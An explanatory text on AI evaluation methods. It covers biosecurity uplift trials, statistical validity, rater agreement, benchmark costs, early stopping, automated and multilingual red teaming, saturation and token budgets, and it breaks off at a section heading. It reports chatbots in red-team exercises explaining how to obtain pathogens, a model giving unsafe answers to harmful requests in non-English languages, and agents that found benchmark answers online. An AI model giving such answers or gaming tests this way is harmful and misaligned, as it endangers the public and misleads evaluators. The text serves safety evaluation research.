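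Most tests cover only one or two such stages. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices grow cells, join pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so even a large effect of AI in this trial would not show whether a novice could obtain them.

The fourth step is the hardest, since nobody can run the real attack to see whether the score predicted it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an indirect check. Before relying on a safe stand-in task, researchers should show that its results predict results on other, similar tasks. The prediction should explain more than 25% of the variation in data that was not used to fit it. This is a modest standard, and it does not test whether results on safe tasks predict results on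 dangerous ones.

The other available evidence is expert opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. They asked how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028, and how a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial might change the answer. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if AI raised novices' success in the trial from 5% to 25%. So the respondents thought the trial measured something relevant, although they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only about double the risk. This is weak support, because the middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

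Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a set of airline-booking tasks on which a software agent that does nothing passes 38% of the time. Rerunning the test with that agent and the same scoring rule will give 38% again, so the score is reliable, but it doesn't measure skill at booking flights. Evaluators can check reliability by repeating the test, but they need evidence from outside the test to check validity.

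### Three methods on one question

Suppose a developer wants to know whether chatbots help an untrained person make a virus. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026). This is good evidence of what the model knows, but no novice took part. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know enough to ask them or to notice a wrong answer.

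SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts who had red-teamed chatbots described them explaining how to obtain and modify pathogens. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that one gave him steps he hadn't asked for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. The experts' exercise can't settle that dispute, because it had no comparison group of people attempting the same tasks with a search engine. It did lead one company to add safeguards, though Relman thought they were insufficient.

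An uplift trial supplies the missing comparison between people with and without AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial is the most valid of the three methods for this question because it tests novices in a laboratory and compares AI with the alternative, but it is also by far the slowest.

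### Calculating uplift

One of the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial was to keep human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), and without it 42 of 76 (55.3%). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an uplift of about 14 percentage points. Its standard error is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the success rates with and without AI and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the groups. Here that comes to 7.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about −2 to +29 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit and also with none.

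Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it, which gives a ratio of 1.25 in this example. Ratios are easier to compare across tasks, but they don't show the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% are both fivefold. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If 2% of unaided people can do a task, a control group of 76 will contain no successes about one time in five.

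Researchers also report odds ratios, which readers often mistake for ratios of success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a difference of roughly 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.5.

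The same caution applies to the UK's trial, where a reader needs both groups' success rates to know how much the model helped. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with non-experts using only the internet. If 5% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 20% would have succeeded with AI. If 40% had, about 76% would have succeeded with AI, which is less than double.

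### What random assignment adds and what it costs

If participants chose whether to use AI, those who chose it might also be more motivated or better at biology, and nobody could tell whether AI, motivation or skill caused their success. If participants are instead assigned at random, any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance, which the confidence interval accounts for.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. One principle is transparency, and the others are kinds of validity:

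- Construct validity: the outcome measure captures the ability in question.
- Internal validity: access to the AI caused the difference between the groups.
- External validity: the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings.
- Statistical conclusion validity: the numbers are strong enough for the claim.

Random assignment mainly protects internal validity, and it can fail to do even that. People in the control group may secretly use AI, more people may drop out of one group than the other, or a company may update the model partway through the study. The guidelines therefore recommend monitoring compliance and using the same model version throughout.

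Hong and colleagues followed most of this advice. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using publicly verifiable random numbers, and the staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group. Four of its 76 members later admitted occasionally using AI for study help, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. However, the organisers did not keep the same models throughout. They gave the AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out, both in the last weeks of the trial. This is realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but it means the result applies to the chatbots of summer 2025 as a group, not to any one of them.

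Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of their participants. They randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work either with AI or without it. Ten others, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions from task to task. Alternating keeps differences in ability between people from affecting the comparison. But these ten answered the multiple-choice questions that produced the study's best-known scores, and ten people are a small sample from which to draw conclusions about novices in general.

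Trials are slow. The one by Hong and colleagues, which the non-profit Active Site ran, took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Usually only a few weeks are available before a release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and its findings described old models by the time the paper appeared, almost eight months after the first laboratory session.

Money is less of an obstacle. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Once organisers have recruited participants, adding another model costs little. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still indicate real danger, and using benchmarks for the releases in between. It acknowledges that this schedule suits only releases that a company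 can reverse. After a worrying trial, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and describes ways to make the trials easier to run, including standard task libraries and evaluation infrastructure that tracks versions.

Choosing a sample size is harder, because the right size depends on success rates that nobody knows in advance. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core work. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

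Methodologists disagree about how strong the evidence from such a trial should be. The 2026 guidelines call for a significance level of 0.005 before anyone claims a new causal effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 0.05, with enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. The stricter level is sensible for a scientist announcing a discovery, but it is a poor rule for a developer, who could run a small trial, fail to reach 0.005 and report "no significant uplift".

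Vaccaro and colleagues propose an equivalence test, which requires the developer to name a dangerous effect size and show that the data exclude it. For the core work, Hong and colleagues found a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, but it does not exclude a doubling.

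### Results at the keyboard and at the bench

Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, work alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

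Most experts had expected AI to help more than it did. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median prediction for finishing the core work was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment task, on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 |
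| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 |
| Virus design task, key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 |
| Core laboratory work, all three tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

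The first four rows are average scores, and the last two are shares of people who succeeded. The laboratory trial also found benefits that don't show in the final success rates. The AI group grew its cells successfully about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

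On computer tasks, trials and benchmarks mostly agree. Models score well on virology questions, and novices who use them improve, in this case exceeding the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. The UK institute's protocol result is also consistent with this, and it is better grounded than most because staff checked the marking scheme by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory. Under that scheme, a protocol scoring below 5 out of 10 lacks something essential.

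Written plans for whole attacks are an exception. Gupta and colleagues had 139 people plan a biological attack, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts judged 19% of the AI-assisted biology results to contain expert-level instruction, yet the plans were not materially better than those of people without the model. Of the four kinds of weapon studied, only radiological ones showed material uplift. But the test for material uplift was demanding. It required a significant improvement both in plans that people wrote with the model from the start and in plans they revised with it.

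In the virus design task in the table, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method, and participants with AI no longer had an advantage. Measured uplift depends on what the control group already has, so a developer can shrink it by giving that group good materials.

The benchmarks that most closely resembled the laboratory work best predicted its results. In computer tests, the UK institute had found that models struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA, from start to finish, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had the same trouble because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. General virology scores and the fragment task in the table did not reveal this problem, although the people who did well on the fragment task could program and the laboratory novices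 were not chosen for that skill.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that untrained users bring out only part of what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and everyone had received only four hours of general training in using chatbots. If this is the main reason, the trial understates what a practised attacker could do. Participants who used AI more heavily were not clearly better at growing cells, which counts against this explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

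Another explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice, which exam questions don't test. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Yet over half of the control group managed to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence. Benchmarks can cover some of the missing skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that require models to interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous results that published papers tend to leave out, but these tasks don't test manual skill.

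The third possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that chatbots often produced plausible but wrong answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this idea in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by rereading the participants' chats and notebooks.

The notebooks showed that, of the 60 people in the AI group who requested DNA materials, 27 used wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) made the correct plasmids. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. That count was a reliable measure of what people requested, but it was not a valid measure of whether they knew what to use,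 because many of the 56 had requested several fragments, of which only some were right.

The 41% is probably higher than the whole group would have achieved with good advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis is the strongest evidence for any of the three explanations, at least for the DNA task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

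A repeat of the trial would help separate the explanations. If bad advice was the main problem, newer models should raise success without any other change. If the problem was how people used the models, training the users better should raise it. If the problem was a lack of manual skill, neither would help much. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that only 7% of an AI-assisted group would finish the core work in a 2026 repeat. They made this prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis.

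### When expert raters disagree

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer, but a written attack plan needs expert judgement, and experts disagree. In Gupta and colleagues' study, two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If two ratings differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, an additional expert rated the plan, and the researchers averaged the results. Two experts could therefore differ by two points without prompting an additional rating, even though the study counted a one-point difference between groups as material uplift.

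Random disagreement of this size mostly averages out over dozens of plans, but a bias shared by the experts does not. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, and the 2026 guidelines warn that fluent or wordy text can raise scores without any gain in ability. Experts who like that style would give AI-assisted plans higher marks even without knowing which plans those were.

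Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two experts each judge 10 of 100 plans to be workable, but they agree on only five of those. They also agree that 85 plans are unworkable, so their raw agreement is 90%. Two people marking 10% of plans at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two fixed raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

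Corrected for chance, the two experts' agreement is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For a closely related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is released. These two experts would fall well short of both. The developer could report that 5% of the plans were workable by counting those both experts accepted, or 15% by counting those either expert accepted.

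Rating errors also distort measured uplift. Suppose the true share of workable plans is 10% without the model and 30% with it. If raters recognise 80% of the workable plans and wrongly accept 20% of the others, they will report 26% and 38%. The measured uplift is then 12 points instead of 20, so the model looks less dangerous than it is. With numerical ratings, random error doesn't bias the average difference, but it widens the confidence interval. If half of the variation in scores comes from the raters, a trial needs about twice as many participants to be as precise.

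Evaluators often leave out the figures that would reveal such problems. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, chosen to illustrate common failures, and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban and three language models classified the papers separately and agreed well on whether each paper reported such a statistic (alpha = 0.83). They agreed less on whether the statistic suited the paper's design. Depending on the rater, 61% to 84% of the papers had a missing, incomplete or unsuitable statistic.

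## Estimating how a method scales

A method that gives valid results on one model can still be impractical to repeat on twenty models, or uninformative on a much stronger model next year. People use "scalability" for both problems. A multiple-choice exam is easy to repeat on twenty models, but evaluators learn little from it once every model answers nearly all the questions correctly. An uplift trial takes too long to repeat for each release, but it could still measure how much a model with full marks in the exam helps a novice. Evaluators should therefore estimate separately how much time and money it takes to repeat a test and how strong models can get before the test stops working.

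### What repetition costs

Let *F* be the cost of building a test, including the work of finding out how well people do on it. Let *a* be the cost of preparing one model, for example by connecting it to the tools it will need, and let *c* be the cost of running that model through the test once. If *M* models each take the test *k* times,

total cost = F + M(a + kc)

The average cost per model is *F*/*M* + *a* + *kc*. Testing more models spreads out the cost of building the test, but each new model adds *a* + *kc* to the total. *M* can grow quickly if every fine-tuned copy counts as a model.

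*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The models' 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 an attempt and $4,400 a model. This covers computing but not staff time or the cost of creating the benchmarks, which other researchers had already built. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week until the team wrote shared software that cut the work to hours.

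The cost of a particular test can differ greatly from these averages. The cheapest of the nine benchmarks cost $13 per evaluation on average, and the most expensive cost over $450. The team never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark, a set of web-browsing tasks, because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 for a full run of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning.

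Much of the variation in cost comes from the scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a project called Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. One GAIA run that cost $2,828 scored 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. Before setting a budget, an evaluator should try a few tasks with the exact model and scaffold the evaluation will use.

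Most of these figures are also based on each agent attempting each task once. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Hugging Face calculates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or about 3% of the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

Methods differ in whether they need human time once or for every model. For RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours in total, and METR can compare every later model with the same results. A red team has to put in new hours for each model. If ten experts spend two 40-hour weeks on each one, twenty models take 16,000 hours. The participants in Hong and colleagues' uplift trial had almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time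 in total. A trial of next year's model would need new recruits, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices.

| Method | One-time cost | Cost of a later model | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | About $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (METR) | Model calls | Hours |
| Agent benchmark | Five months' work for Zero Energy (Engadget) | Median run of $22 to $276 on seven benchmarks (Ndzomga) | Weeks in sequence, hours in parallel (Kapoor and colleagues) |
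| Expert red team | Recruitment and instructions | 800 expert hours in the example above | 18 days for SecureBio's whole evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Uplift trial | Protocol, laboratory and marking scheme | Up to 24,000 participant hours for a trial of the same size | More than a year (METR) |

### Stopping early

An evaluator can reduce *k* by ending a test once more trials would add little. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that makes this decision while the test is running. It works as follows:

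1. The evaluator divides the test into groups, usually one for each combination of model and task, shuffles the questions, and chooses how precise the estimates must be.
2. After each batch of trials, optstop estimates the success rate on each question and in each group. It also calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right.
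3. When an interval is narrower than the target, optstop stops repeating that question or closes the whole group. A target of 0.05 means 2.5 percentage points either way.
4. It also stops if the interval has practically ceased to narrow, even if it is still wide.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which gives rare successes more time to appear.
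6. A group that meets neither stopping rule runs to its full planned budget.

Pilditch tried this in nine settings, using three kinds of score at three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, typically 200 questions answered ten times. The models completed every trial, so Pilditch could compare the full result with the result where optstop would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average and 2.2 at most. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, optstop would have stopped testing GPT-4o after 815 of 1,980 trials.

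The saving depends on how wasteful the original plan was, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges. Pilditch also took plain samples of the size at which optstop stopped, and for pass-or-fail questions their averages came within 1.7 points of the full result. An evaluator who had planned a smaller test would therefore have saved about as much, but would have had to guess the right size beforehand, which optstop makes unnecessary. Optstop also doesn't change the length of each attempt, which matters because AISI has found that tight budgets per attempt make models look weaker than they are.

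Early stopping can make a safety test miss a harm that only one question covers. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 trials, too few to ask all 200 questions even once.

The other drawback is that optstop can stop too early when successes are rare. In simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%, a version without the safeguard in the fifth step stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. The full version continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% for this experiment. At the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered it. Someone testing for a rare but dangerous ability should raise the threshold, or fix the number of trials in advance based on the largest acceptable failure rate.

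### Using fewer tasks

Evaluators can also drop tasks altogether, which saves a lot of computing on ordinary question sets. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of such sets, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, and each task is long. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks on which earlier agents had a pass rate between 30% and 70%, because a task that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails does little to distinguish between them. In a simple statistical model, the information from a task with pass rate *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks.

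Rankings held up much better than score predictions. With the best selection method in each test, at least 90% of pairs of agents stayed in the right order, even when the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds. Predictions of an agent's full score explained 90% of the variation in the easiest test, but only 65% with unfamiliar scaffolds and 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents.

The smaller set is therefore good enough for choosing between two agents, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the actual score. The filter also discards the tasks that earlier agents almost always failed, and success on one of those may be the earliest sign of a new ability.

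### Letting AI models do the marking

PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and marks the results against 8,316 criteria, far too many for experts to check after every run. An AI grader based on OpenAI's o3-mini marks the results for $66 a paper, compared with about $400 for the agent's work. With the larger o1 as grader, marking would cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempt. A reduced version of the benchmark cuts the cost of marking to $10 by never running the agent's code, so it no longer tests whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

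Accuracy is harder to establish than price. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvalAgent, a system that writes tests for other AI agents. Three experts and an AI grader compared its tests with those of a general coding assistant. The AI grader picked the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but it agreed with them on only 150 of 200 (75%) detailed judgements. The experts preferred EvalAgent 79.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose EvalAgent would have done about as well on the detailed judgements.

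EvalAgent could reduce *F*. It raised the share of tests that worked and gave meaningful results on the first run from 17.5% to 65%. Someone still has to notice that the other 35% are broken, and some broken tests run without an error and give the same score whatever the agent does.

AI models are more clearly useful when there are too many records for people to read. Kapoor and colleagues collected 2.5 billion tokens of agent activity and used software to search part of it for suspicious behaviour. The search found agents that had found the benchmark's answers online, and a scaffold whose instructions contained examples from the test. The team discarded that scaffold's results and checked a sample of the flagged records by hand.

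### Automated red teaming and the missing harms

Automating red teaming could save more than automating most other methods, because a human red team has to repeat its work for every model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites three studies from 2025 that compare human and automated attackers on established tests, including *The automation advantage in AI red teaming* by Mulla and colleagues. The automated attackers found more vulnerabilities, faster and more cheaply. Some readers have concluded that human red teams are becoming unnecessary.

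Gaikwad accepts the finding but not the conclusion. The people who write such tests decide beforehand which harms count. Software can search for the harms on their list more thoroughly than people can, but searching harder will not reveal that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad thinks the omissions follow a pattern, because the test writers mostly write in English and have American or British law in mind.

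Other fields have made similar mistakes. Cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of banking systems, until a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, researchers found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

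To test the idea on an AI model, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages combined. The 375 answers are not independent trials, because each language used the same 75 requests, but the result doesn't depend on pooling them. If the model were as safe in Swahili as in English, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. For Tagalog, the corresponding figure is about 3%.

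The individual percentages are less reliable, because software translated the requests and judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad also left out 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba song lyrics even if it didn't refuse. A low rate of harmful answers in a language may only mean that the model is bad at that language.

This experiment is good evidence that English-only tests miss failures, but weak evidence that people are needed to find them, because software ran all of it on a laptop in about two hours. A better test would compare native speakers with an automated attacker that starts from an English list, and count the unlisted harms that each finds. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if the attacker did as well, but has not run the comparison. A current model might propose missing categories if asked, and contests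 on a fixed list can't measure how well it would do this.

Gaikwad argues that developers can't rely on user reports after release to reveal the missing harms, because the main incident databases draw mostly on English-language news and are likely to have the same gaps.

Even if the argument about people is wrong, the objection affects how an evaluator should spend money. Automated attackers reduce the cost of testing each new model against a list of harms. Describing a new kind of harm is a one-time cost, part of *F*, because software can then test every later model for it. A developer who automates red teaming should therefore put some of the saved expert hours into extending the list, and hire people who know the places and languages in which customers will use the model. Gaikwad also wants benchmark authors to state which languages, jurisdictions and uses they have left out, which would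 cost almost nothing and show buyers what the benchmark doesn't cover.

### When every strong model passes

Cheap repetition is worth little once the strongest models all score near the top of a test, a condition called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error to expect from a limited number of questions:

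R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *SE* is the standard error of their difference. An index near 1 means the gap is no larger than noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

That count depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on 400 questions. The index is 0.86 (high saturation) if these are treated as 20 questions, but 0.05 (low) if all 400 are used. Akhtar and colleagues report that using the full number leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same but keeps only 18% of them in the same category, so the index is better for comparing two benchmarks than for deciding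 that one is saturated.

Some of their findings about the causes of saturation also need careful interpretation. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample contained only four private benchmarks, so this finding gives Scale AI little reason to publish the questions in DualChem. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the formula makes this likely because more questions reduce the standard error.

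One benchmark can saturate while another still separates models of the same generation. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), which covers releases up to March 2026, reports that the top five coding models score within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but their scores on GPQA Diamond span 9.1 points.

For safety, how models rank matters less than what a score can rule out. A saturated test of a dangerous ability can no longer support a claim that a new model lacks that ability. Other methods have ceilings too. For example, experts can't reliably grade an attack plan they don't understand.

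When a test saturates, evaluators need a harder one, and falling prices help with this less than they seem to. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents. The decline slows as more time passes after a score is first reached. *Tarihin en hızlı ucuzlayan teknolojisi yapay zeka oldu*, a report on the study by the Turkish news outlet TGRT Haber, gives a fall of 66% a quarter at first and 32% after two years, which is equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year.

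These figures describe the cheapest model that can reach an old score. An evaluator testing a new frontier model has to pay for that model, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Harder tests also require more work from the model. Attempting one PaperBench paper costs more than a thousand times as much as answering a GPQA question did with o3.

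Cheaper computing doesn't make human baselines cheaper either. The forum estimate for 50 new 32-hour tasks was over a million dollars for the specialists' time alone. If 20 models are tested before the tasks saturate, *F*/*M* is at least $50,000 a model, about 11 times what Kapoor and colleagues spent running each model on their benchmarks. If only four are tested, it is at least $250,000. Zero Energy was beaten within the year its makers expected it to last, so evaluators should budget for tests that saturate sooner than planned.

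## Reading the learning curves of models and evaluators

Even a hard, well-made test will make a model look weak if the evaluator ends each attempt too soon. A capability curve shows how much this matters by plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time the model has used a given number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). To draw one, the evaluator gives each attempt a generous token budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. Suppose a model makes five attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens each. It succeeds in three of them, after 0.5, 3 and 8 million tokens, and runs out of tokens in the other two. Its score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

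A curve drawn this way never falls. If it is still rising at the largest budget, more tokens would probably have led to more successes, so the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### How much the budget changes the score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though no benchmark included all 12. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tested on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in only five of these attempts was it told after each submission whether its answer was right. It could resubmit up to 999 times, and when the record of its work grew too long to handle, it replaced the older part with a summary. For the two hacking benchmarks, the team reused AISI's data from a very similar set-up.

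The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
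| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

For both large gains, the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, gives figures that seem to conflict with the table. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions (where the exam stopped at 5 million). AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. The software figures differ from the table's mainly because the table starts from the budgets of published evaluations, which already allow up to 7.3 or 16 million tokens. Most of the improvement comes before that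 starting point.

Hacking tasks need the largest token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

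Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take a model more tokens. AISI measured this relationship on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, using the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed at each. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions, though tasks vary a lot around this trend. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a safety evaluator cares about most.

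Small budgets also hide differences between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably. Their improvements in token efficiency were less consistent.

### An eight-hour threshold

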